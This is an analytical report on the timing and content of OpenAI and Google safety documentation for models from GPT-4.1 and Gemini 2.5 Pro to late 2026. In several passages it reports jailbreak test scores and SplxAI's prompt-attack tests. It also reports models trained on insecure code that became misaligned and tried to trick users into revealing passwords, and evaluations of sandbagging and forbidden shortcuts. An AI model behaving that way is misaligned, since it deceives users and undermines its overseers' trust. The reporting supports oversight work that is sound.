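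Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the AI security company SplxAI, told CyberScoop that OpenAI's distinction between frontier and fine-tuned models was consistent but didn't fit how the company had advertised GPT-4.1. OpenAI kept comparing it with GPT-4o, which was very popular with businesses, so he expected many of them to treat GPT-4.1 as the successor and switch.

Jurinčić's point is stronger, because a customer replacing GPT-4o cares about how the new model differs from it. A bank with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for example, has no reason to care whether o3 is more intelligent than both models.

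### The scores that OpenAI published a month later

On the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT, OpenAI launched its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page with test results for many of its models. The hub included the first official safety scores made public for GPT-4.1. The table compares the scores that VentureBeat reported from the hub with those in the February system card for GPT-4.5. Higher scores are better in every row.

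| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harder harmful requests | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Obeying the system message over the user | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-4o on four of the five tests, and slightly better on three of those. The exception is StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common jailbreak techniques, where GPT-4.1 did badly, scoring 0.23. For each harmful request, OpenAI measures how safely the model responds to only the 10% of techniques that work best against it, so the score doesn't mean that 77% of all jailbreaks succeed. According to eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'* (2025), scores on the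 hub ranged from 0.23 to 0.85, which puts GPT-4.1 at the bottom.

The comparison is approximate, because OpenAI may have changed the test or the version of GPT-4o between February and May, but the drop from 0.37 to 0.23 is large compared with the other differences between the two models. The gap with o1 is far larger. It is the best evidence against relying on a stronger model's card, because o1 was better at science and mathematics and also much harder to jailbreak.

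The good scores are less reassuring than they look. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) that its standard test of harmful requests no longer gave a useful signal, because recent models passed it almost perfectly. That card also doesn't make up for the missing GPT-4.1 card. It mainly compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o and o3, and its StrongReject scores, which include 0.94 to 0.98 for GPT-4o, can't be compared with GPT-4.1's 0.23 because they were calculated by a different method.

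### Independent tests

Outsiders had started testing GPT-4.1 well before the hub opened. SplxAI published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) eight days after the release. The company built a chatbot for a fictional financial firm, gave it detailed security instructions, and ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The scenarios covered eleven categories, including data theft, phishing and off-topic requests.

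GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as often as GPT-4o when given the same instructions, according to SplxAI's summary (the body of the report gives the figure as three times). SplxAI then edited the instructions to follow OpenAI's advice for the new model, which made the results worse. The clearest difference was in requests outside the chatbot's job, such as writing code or answering trivia questions. GPT-4o completed about 9% of these and GPT-4.1 nearly 30%.

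SplxAI attributes this to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally. GPT-4o would infer from a general rule that it shouldn't help with something, but GPT-4.1 needed a more explicit rule, and nobody can list everything a chatbot shouldn't do. Literal instruction-following could also explain why GPT-4.1 did slightly better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, where the conflict is presumably clear. When SplxAI rewrote the instructions from scratch, GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks. Jurinčić told CyberScoop that the rewrite took his team four to five hours.

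These results call for caution because SplxAI sells security testing, hasn't published the full list of scenarios, and didn't try the rewritten instructions on GPT-4o. A banking chatbot that converts units for a customer is also not very dangerous. The launch post recommends being "explicit and specific" and links to a guide, though SplxAI complained that it didn't mention the need to change old instructions. The post doesn't warn that instructions written for GPT-4o might protect a product less well after the switch. That warning would have been very useful in a system card, whether or not GPT-4.1 was a frontier model.

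Owain Evans and his colleagues tested how further training on insecure code affects GPT-4.1. Earlier work showed that such training can make GPT-4o behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. AINews reported that GPT-4.1 showed new malicious behaviour after this training, including attempts to trick users into revealing their passwords. Training on secure code didn't have this effect.

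Later experiments suggest that GPT-4.1 isn't the only model that becomes less aligned after training on insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models before extra training, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. The researchers asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers. All four models scored lower on alignment after training on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. With a system prompt about coding, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often as the share of insecure code rose, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 followed a similar pattern. These results matter to customers who fine-tune GPT-4.1, but they aren't evidence that GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning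 was less aligned than GPT-4o.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in the summer of 2025 and found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would all cooperate with human misuse and "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model", VentureBeat reported. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it rated o3 as better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had published cards for GPT-4o and o4-mini, so having a card doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

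There is good evidence that GPT-4.1 was worse than GPT-4o at resisting StrongReject jailbreaks and at handling off-topic requests under old instructions, but weak evidence that it was worse more broadly.

### Could the hub replace a system card?

The hub has some advantages over a card. It compares many models on the same tests, including models that have no card. OpenAI can also add scores to it after launch, while a card usually describes a model as it was on the day of its release, and sometimes an earlier version, as with o1.

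But the hub contains much less than a system card. OpenAI described it as a "subset" of its safety tests, limited to text and to four topics: harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. It doesn't cover hacking, biological weapons or a model's ability to act on its own, and it has no equivalent of the work by Apollo Research and METR in the GPT-4.5 card. It also includes no explanation of why OpenAI considered a particular model safe enough to release. Readers couldn't learn from the hub whether OpenAI had expected GPT-4.1's score of 0.23, whether other safeguards made up for it or whether the company planned to fix it. OpenAI advised people to read the hub's results alongside its system cards and Preparedness assessments, which wasn't possible for GPT-4.1.

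OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically, but it is unclear whether the company still does. In October 2025 OpenAI still listed the hub in an overview of its safety work. By August 2026 OpenAI was sending readers of its safety page to its "deployment safety hub", according to a copy of the page kept by ConductAtlas. The front page of that site, where OpenAI lists its cards and addenda, doesn't mention the older hub.

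OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, nine months after adding it, but left it available to developers through the API.

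## Why did Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety documents come after its release?

Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But within a week, Google opened the model to every user of its Gemini app. The first card came out 22 days after the release and had no results on dangerous capabilities, which took up to 45 days after the release to appear. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 wasn't advanced enough to need a card, but Google couldn't argue the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it had introduced it as its most intelligent model.

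### From the release to the lawmakers' letter

These were the main events of 2025:

- 25 March: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under the label "experimental". Google DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".
- By 31 March: all Gemini users had access, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025).
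- 2 April: a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote a week later in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.
- 16 April: Google published the first model card.
- 6 May: Google released an updated version of the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06).
- 9 May: Google published a revised card that covered both versions and included tests for dangerous capabilities.
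- Late June: Google published a longer technical report, and on 27 June it revised the card for the last time.
- 29 August: Fortune reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises.

The table counts the days from each stage of access to each version of the card.

| Stage of access | First card, 16 April | Revised card, 9 May | Last revision, 27 June |
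|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental release, 25 March | 22 days | 45 days | 94 days |
| All Gemini users, by 31 March | At least 16 days | At least 39 days | At least 88 days |
| Updated model, 6 May | Card came before this version | 3 days | 52 days |

The dangerous-capability results may have come out slightly before 9 May. In the May card, Google corrected a chart and several scores that hadn't appeared in the April card, so there must have been another version in between. Google DeepMind's public list of cards gives only the June date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it doesn't show these earlier versions.

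### What the first card left out

The April version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was about six pages long. Much of it covered the model's inputs and outputs, the chips Google trained it on and its scores on ordinary benchmarks. The description of the training data (web documents, code, images, audio and video) was general enough to fit almost any large model.

The safety results were five numbers from automated tests, each measured as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, two generations earlier. For example, the new model's text answers broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often. Google gave no absolute rates, so readers couldn't tell whether violations had fallen from 5% to 1.4% or from 40% to 36.4%.

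Google also listed red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. It gave hardly any detail on the red teaming and no results for the framework tests. The main safety limitations it named were that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy". Readers had to wait for further reports to learn anything about weapons or hacking. Google promised to publish these reports at regular intervals, "including one coming soon".

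Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called this documentation "meager" and saw it as part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he said the documents might have been late because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had a new policy of withholding the results until it had released the model to everyone. Google also said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might mean no separate results for versions adapted to coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

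Before the card came out, the newsletter Transformer had raised a more specific concern in *Google breaks its promises*. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Transformer pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models, so it might increase that risk too, and nobody outside Google could tell whether it did. The April card didn't address this concern, but Google published several pages on it three weeks later.

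### What Google added in May

The revised *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had 17 pages, more than half of them about dangerous capabilities. Google published the results that had been "coming soon" as a chapter of the card. It also dropped its promise of regular reports and wrote instead that it might update model cards from time to time, for example with new evaluations.

Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets a lower alert threshold for each as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reach any critical level, but it did reach the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. A model at the critical level in that area could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach that level, so it was testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The alert threshold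 result was probably the most important safety finding about the model, and the April card didn't mention it.

On biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google found that the model gave more accurate and detailed answers than its predecessors, "potentially lowering barriers" for attackers with few resources. But the model didn't consistently enable anyone to complete the hardest steps. So the answer to Transformer's question was that the risk had risen somewhat but was still below Google's threshold. Google said outside testers had also examined these risks, but it reported only its own results.

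The content-safety scores also changed, even for the version of the model that Google had released in March. Its advantage over Gemini 1.5 Pro shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8 on images and from 12.6 to 4.3 on following instructions safely, but grew from 3.6 to 7.0 on text. Google had improved its tests and warned readers not to compare the new figures with those in older cards. That is a legitimate reason for the changes, but it means the few safety numbers in the first card were not very reliable.

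In other respects, the May card documents the update well. Google put the March and May versions' scores side by side, so readers can see that the new version did worse on nine of the eleven benchmarks with scores for both, mostly by small margins. The gains were on two of the three coding benchmarks, and coding was what Google had set out to improve. The new version also did better on four of the five content-safety measures and slightly worse on the multilingual one.

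For dangerous capabilities, Google mostly relied on its tests of the March version instead of repeating them on the May version. It sets its alert thresholds far enough below the critical levels that, if a model stays under the alert, any model developed before the next round of tests should stay under the critical level. This assumes that capabilities grow fairly gradually. The March version had already reached the alert in cybersecurity, so Google repeated some of those tests. The May version solved 22 of 48 challenges and the March version solved 21, and both solved 4 of the 12 hardest. This is a sensible way to save effort on a minor update, and Google explained which tests it had skipped, so readers can judge its reasoning.

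### Had Google tested for dangerous capabilities before the release?

Google said in a statement on 2 April that it had tested the model before releasing it, and mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Development evaluations track a model's progress during and after training, while assurance evaluations are standard safety tests run by people outside the team that built the model. In its cards, Google treats tests for dangerous capabilities as a separate category, which it didn't mention in the statement.

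The April card was more reassuring than the May card. In April, Google wrote that it had carried out a range of evaluations "prior to release", and it listed the tests under the Frontier Safety Framework among them. In the May card, Google removed the words "prior to release" and moved the framework tests from the list to a separate sentence. Google also explained that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

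Google may have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on its predecessor's results and finished the new tests afterwards, much as Bankston suspected. Or it may only have edited the text. Google gave no dates for the tests in either card, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Google would not necessarily have broken its own rules by releasing the model before the tests. It said that it tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, and the alert threshold is set below the critical level to allow for the time between tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, so the system arguably worked. But if the tests came after 25 March, Google released the model without knowing that it had reached the alert threshold.

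### How experimental was it?

TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported on 3 April that Google considered Gemini 2.5 Pro an experimental release and planned to publish the card later. When Fortune asked about its promises to governments, Google called any suggestion that it had broken them "inaccurate" and said that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version.

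Developers have a reasonable case for documenting a model only when it is finished. Google replaced the March version after 42 days and changed several of its tests over the same period, so a full report on that version would soon have been out of date. A short delay would have been easy to defend if Google had given the model to a few hundred testers who had agreed to report problems.

However, Google gave the experimental model to all Gemini users. It also offered the model to developers through AI Studio, and Fortune reported that Google was making it widely available to US college students. The risk that a model helps someone plan a cyberattack or gives an ordinary user bad advice depends on how capable the model is, how well its safeguards work and who can use it. The "experimental" label didn't limit any of these once the model was in the app.

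Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market as quickly as possible and look into its safety later. The comparison is a little unfair to Google's testing, at least some of which was done before the release. It fits the publication of the documents better, because people were already using the model when Google had yet to publish the evidence that it was safe.

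Google's explanation also didn't cover all of its missing cards. TechCrunch found that Gemini 2.0 Flash had no card either, although that model was not merely experimental. The card for 2.0 Flash is dated 15 April, one day before the first card for 2.5 Pro. It seems that Google was behind on its model cards in general, and that the "experimental" label was a convenient justification in one case.

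Another problem with tying documents to general availability is that a model may never become generally available. Gemini 2.0 Pro never did, so the rule never required Google to publish a card for it. Google eventually published some of the model's results on dangerous capabilities as a comparison in the May card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In practice, Google didn't follow the rule. It published the April and May cards while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a preview, and left only the technical report for later. In that report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google wrote that the 2.5 models had kept "robust" safety metrics while becoming much more helpful than the two previous generations.

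The British lawmakers wanted to close the loophole. In a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable for all future releases. They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing each model, and to say when the tests took place.

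The first request is the most useful because it replaces a label Google chooses with a fact anyone can check. If Google had accepted that definition in March 2025 and promised a card on the day of deployment, no one would have argued over whether the card was late.

Google replied in August that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through safety checks by outsiders, among them the UK's AI Security Institute. In April it hadn't answered Fortune's question about whether the British institute or its American counterpart had tested the model. In August it answered only for the British institute, and it still didn't say when the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 or what it had found.

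### Google's record since

Google has published the cards for its main models much faster since the summer of 2025. Its list gives the date of each card's latest revision, so a card may have first appeared earlier than the table shows, but it can't have appeared later.

| Model | Opened to users | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | First card 16 April; dangerous-capability results by 9 May; technical report in June |
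| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Card 1 August |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card 18 November; separate framework report the same month |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Card 19 February; no separate report listed by July |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Card 19 May; no separate report listed by July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Mid-October 2026 | Card and safety post 13 October; separate report the same month |
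| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 for some cyber defenders; 10 November for the public | No card listed in early November |

Google wrote a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, which partly addressed Bankston's worry that reporting "once per model family" would leave specialised versions undocumented.

With Gemini 3 Pro, Google stopped using the preview label as a reason to delay publishing model cards. It offered Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to developers as previews, with model cards available on the day of release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes more information about training data, distribution and intended uses than earlier cards.

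Google published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under the Frontier Safety Framework. It covers threat modelling, or working out how an attacker could use the model to cause severe harm and how bad the result might be. Google DeepMind drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and admitted that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain". The 2.5 Pro card showed that the model had stayed below a threshold, but explained much less about why a given result should count as dangerous.

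Google didn't publish separate framework reports for the next releases. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed only the one for Gemini 3 Pro. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google put its findings in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) instead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) came out in May, around the time of the Google I/O conference where the company presented the new models. Gemini 3.5 had no separate framework report, and the card gives little detail where one would help.

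The seven-page 3.5 Flash card refers readers to other cards for much of its content. It points to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the architecture, training data, known limitations and safety policies, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Google reasoned that 3.1 Pro was its most capable model overall and had not reached any critical level, and that 3.5 Flash had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the relevant areas. This reasoning closely follows the test in Google's framework for deciding when a later version needs a new assessment.

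Google made an exception for cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. It ran additional tests on 3.5 Flash and found that the model was still below the critical level, but it gave no scores. In May 2025, it had published how many challenges each version of 2.5 Pro solved. The missing scores matter because Google wrote that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding", and both are useful for hacking. Google's conclusion may well be correct, but outsiders have less evidence to check it against than they did a year earlier.

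The content-safety results are more useful than those for 2.5 Pro because Google compared 3.5 Flash with its direct predecessor. Violations fell by 3.9 percentage points on text and 2.6 points in the multilingual test, and didn't change on images. Google also reported that its manual review found most of the failures to be false alarms or not serious.

Google has kept this style for its smaller updates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a card from September, refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for architecture details. Cross-references save Google from repeating itself and show which model an update comes from. But customers have to read several documents to learn about one model, and they can't be sure that every statement about the old model still applies.

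Google published far more documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. On 13 October 2026 it released the model's card and a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, about fifteen times as many as the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It describes independent external tests for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, the kind of information the British lawmakers had asked for. Other sections cover resistance to jailbreaks, the risk of losing control of the model, and whether it recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. Google concluded that the model was automating some parts of AI research but didn't significantly speed up the whole process.

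Google released Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later, in stages. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it the company's strongest model and stressed its cybersecurity skills. At first, only some cyber defenders could use it, through the Fairwind Program. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. The launch post included some security results, such as a 0% success rate for attackers on a prompt injection test. Thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

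Google's list of cards, whose newest entry was from 5 November, did not include Carbon, so the first users had been working with the model for about a week without a listed card. This is much easier to justify than the delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, because Google had restricted access to Carbon to a small group of defenders. The same delay after 10 November would be as hard to defend as the one in 2025.

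## How does OpenAI document updates now?

Since it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI has published a safety document for almost every model it has launched under a new name, usually on the same day. It has been much less consistent about updates that keep the old name. In May and June 2026 it updated ChatGPT's default model twice, and several safety scores changed a lot. OpenAI is first known to have published those scores in August, in the system card for the next model.

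OpenAI had been late with a card even before GPT-4.1. It launched deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan. The system card came out on 25 February, as OpenAI opened the product to more customers. In April the company named deep research as an example of publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", although it had published that card 23 days after the launch.

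### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

The table lists OpenAI's main language models since then, along with some of the updates that kept an old name.

| Release | Available | Safety document | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | Full card |
| GPT-5 Instant, update on sensitive conversations | 3 October 2025 | 27 October | Addendum |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | Same day | Addendum |
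| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Same day | Update to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | Same day | Addendum |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | Same day | Full card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | April, edited 24 April | Full card |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 5 May | Full card |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 28 May 2026 | No separate document known | Scores in the August card |
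| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 24 June 2026 | Unclear | Scores in the August card |
| GPT-5.6, limited preview | 26 June 2026 | Same day | Preview card |
| GPT-5.6, general release | 9 July 2026 | Same day | Full card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | 6 August 2026 | Same day | Card for the update |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day | Full card |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | Same day | Appendix to the Astra card |
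| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | Unclear | Safety section in the launch post |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October update | October 2026 | 7 October | Card for the update |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | 26 October | Addendum to the Astra card |
| GPT-6 Luna, second October update | 29 October 2026 | Exact date unclear | Addendum |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | 17 November | Full card |

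It is hard to predict from a model's name whether OpenAI will publish a new system card or an update to an earlier one. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes OpenAI's safety approach as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so readers need the two earlier documents as well. GPT-5.4 Thinking, another model in the same series, got its own card.

OpenAI may tend to write a full card when a type of model first reaches a capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of the faster "Instant" models that OpenAI treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model of any kind to reach Critical in cybersecurity. But OpenAI has never stated such a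 rule, and GPT-5.6 got a full card without obviously being the first of its type to reach a threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also fits the pattern, because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public after judging it High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI disclosed in the card that both new models had become easier to jailbreak during development and that it had responded by changing what they refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad OpenAI had reported this plainly but thought the change had only partly solved the problem.

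OpenAI documents the smaller GPT-6 models well, but the information is scattered across several documents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* explains that the company trained them with methods similar to those it used for Astra, which is a sensible reason to put their results in an appendix to Astra's card. Two weeks later, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) for the October update. Its list of safety documents then shows an addendum for another update to Luna on 29 October. To follow Luna's safety record through its first five weeks, a customer had to read three documents, one of them mostly about Astra.

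These newer documents cover more than the one for the August update of GPT-5.6, which had no section on alignment. For the October update, OpenAI tested whether the models obey restrictions and whether they admit when something has blocked their work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, includes a test of whether the model takes a forbidden shortcut on a difficult hacking problem.

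OpenAI also adapts its tests to specialised models. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life sciences model and includes tests on subjects such as how coronaviruses enter cells, but it leaves out most of the usual tests of everyday conversation. That seems reasonable if only vetted researchers use the model, and the addendum does have a section on trust-based access.

### The addendum that came 24 days late

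OpenAI's longest known delay since GPT-5 was for the update of 3 October 2025, which changed how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress. OpenAI announced the update that day in its *Model Release Notes*. It wrote that mental health experts had guided the work and that GPT-5 Instant now did "just as well" as the slower GPT-5 Thinking in such conversations, but it gave no figures.

The October addendum compares the new model with the one OpenAI had been using since 15 August, on two new tests that OpenAI wrote. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% on conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, and from 51% to 98% on unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI chose difficult cases on purpose, so these figures don't measure how often either model gave bad answers to distressed users in general. Readers couldn't have learned about the old model's weakness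 in these areas from the original GPT-5 card, because OpenAI wrote the card before the tests existed.

The addendum also contains some slightly worse results, which a company that only wanted to advertise the update would have left out. The updated model answered 52% of the questions wrong in a test of factual knowledge, up from 49%, and its score on extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925.

It is unclear why the addendum took so long. OpenAI published it on the same day as a blog post about the work and new guidance on mental health in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI may have held the results back to announce everything together, or it may have needed the time to run the new tests on the old model. In either case, it could have published the new model's scores on 3 October.

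### How OpenAI edits a published card

OpenAI now changes many of its cards after release. It edited the GPT-5.5 card on 24 April 2026 to describe the safeguards for developers using the model through the API, and put a dated note in the introduction. It marked a new passage in the full GPT-5.6 card "Added August 3, 2026". The passage describes attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI added it 25 days after the general release, so early customers had to decide whether to trust the model with their files and email without this information.

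OpenAI made substantive edits to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after the release, according to the card's change log. It rewrote parts of the alignment section, explaining which tests it had built after training the model and adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also added examples of the model's reasoning and, to "reduce confusion", removed a chart comparing how often different models think about how they will be graded.

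These edits probably made the card more accurate. But anyone who read it in the first six days saw a more confident version, and the log contains only a mention of the deleted chart, not the chart itself. OpenAI could solve this by keeping every old version of a card online.

Outsiders can track the changes, though most that they find are trivial. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' documents, detected a change to the GPT-5.5 card's page on 20 August 2026, but OpenAI had only replaced some links to its recent announcements.

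### The August 2026 update of GPT-5.6

On 6 August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan got a new version of GPT-5.6 Luna as their default, while Plus and Pro subscribers got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The product announcement, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, describes the new Sol as optimised for everyday chats and refers readers to the system card for details of the safety tests.

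In that card, OpenAI compared the new models with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, and often with earlier versions. The table shows some of the results that changed most. Each score is the share of responses that didn't break OpenAI's policies, so higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
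| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
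| Eating disorders, users under 18 | 0.637 | 0.657 | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |

Sol did statistically significantly worse than the June version on gore, sexual content, and self-harm in simulated conversations. The decline on self-harm is the most worrying, with the share of bad responses tripling from 3.3% to 9.9%. The share rose from 3.0% to 8.6% for sexual content and from 17.3% to 23.5% for gore. OpenAI builds these tests around cases that its existing models handle badly, so the rates in ordinary use are far lower.

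Sol's decline on self-harm appeared only in the simulated conversations, where an artificial user reacts to what the model writes and OpenAI checks every reply. In OpenAI's standard test, the conversation is fixed and only the model's final reply is judged. Sol scored 0.934 on that test, almost the same as the June version's 0.937. A shorter document with only the standard test would not have shown the decline.

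Sol scored worse on self-harm than the June version but better than any version before June. The June update had raised the score from 0.852 to 0.967, and Sol lost a little more than half of that gain. OpenAI compared Sol with the June version, which was the fairest baseline because it was the one people were using.

Comparing each model only with its direct predecessor can also hide a gradual decline. The score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.991 in May to 0.939 in June and 0.922 in August. OpenAI accurately reported no significant difference between June and August, but it didn't discuss the larger fall since May.

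Some of the other changes may be due to chance. Judging by the scores, the extremism test could have had just 53 conversations, of which Sol would have failed five and the June version three. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the test, so readers can't easily tell a small problem from noise. OpenAI also noted that Luna differed significantly from the June version on gore, but not that Luna was better.

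### OpenAI's reply to the worse results

For self-harm, OpenAI relied on its trial with real users, which had shown no such decline, and promised to investigate the disagreement.

The trial is relevant evidence, because results from real users matter more than results from simulated ones, but OpenAI didn't say how large it was. In the July card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would give a disallowed response on mental health about 0.02% of the time. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 responses would contain about two bad ones, and an increase to six could be due to chance. A trial with millions of responses would be much more convincing.

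The promise to investigate is also less reassuring because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) contains the same promise in almost the same words. In May, OpenAI saw a decline in emotional reliance that wasn't statistically significant, and said it would look into the disparities between its tests and its trials with users. The August card doesn't report what OpenAI found.

OpenAI said ChatGPT has an extra filter to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. OpenAI also applies stricter limits on sexual content and gore to anyone it believes is under 18. It ran these tests without the filters, so the scores exaggerate the problem in the finished product, but it gave no figures on how well the filters work. It mentioned no extra protection against gore for adults.

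The same two categories had already got worse in May, when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant and gave the same explanation. In July, the GPT-5.6 family's scores were similar except on gore. OpenAI seems to accept some decline here as long as the filters work, which may be reasonable for gore in fiction, for example. This choice would be easier to judge if OpenAI stated how low a score could go before it delayed a release.

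The July card had a better way of estimating the effect on users. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the results. From these, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The August card has no such forecast, although the update was going to most of ChatGPT's users.

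### What OpenAI retested for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI kept the July designations for both models, but it didn't repeat every test.

| Area | What OpenAI did in August | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High threshold | Ran four tests; each model exceeded the preset mark on three | High |
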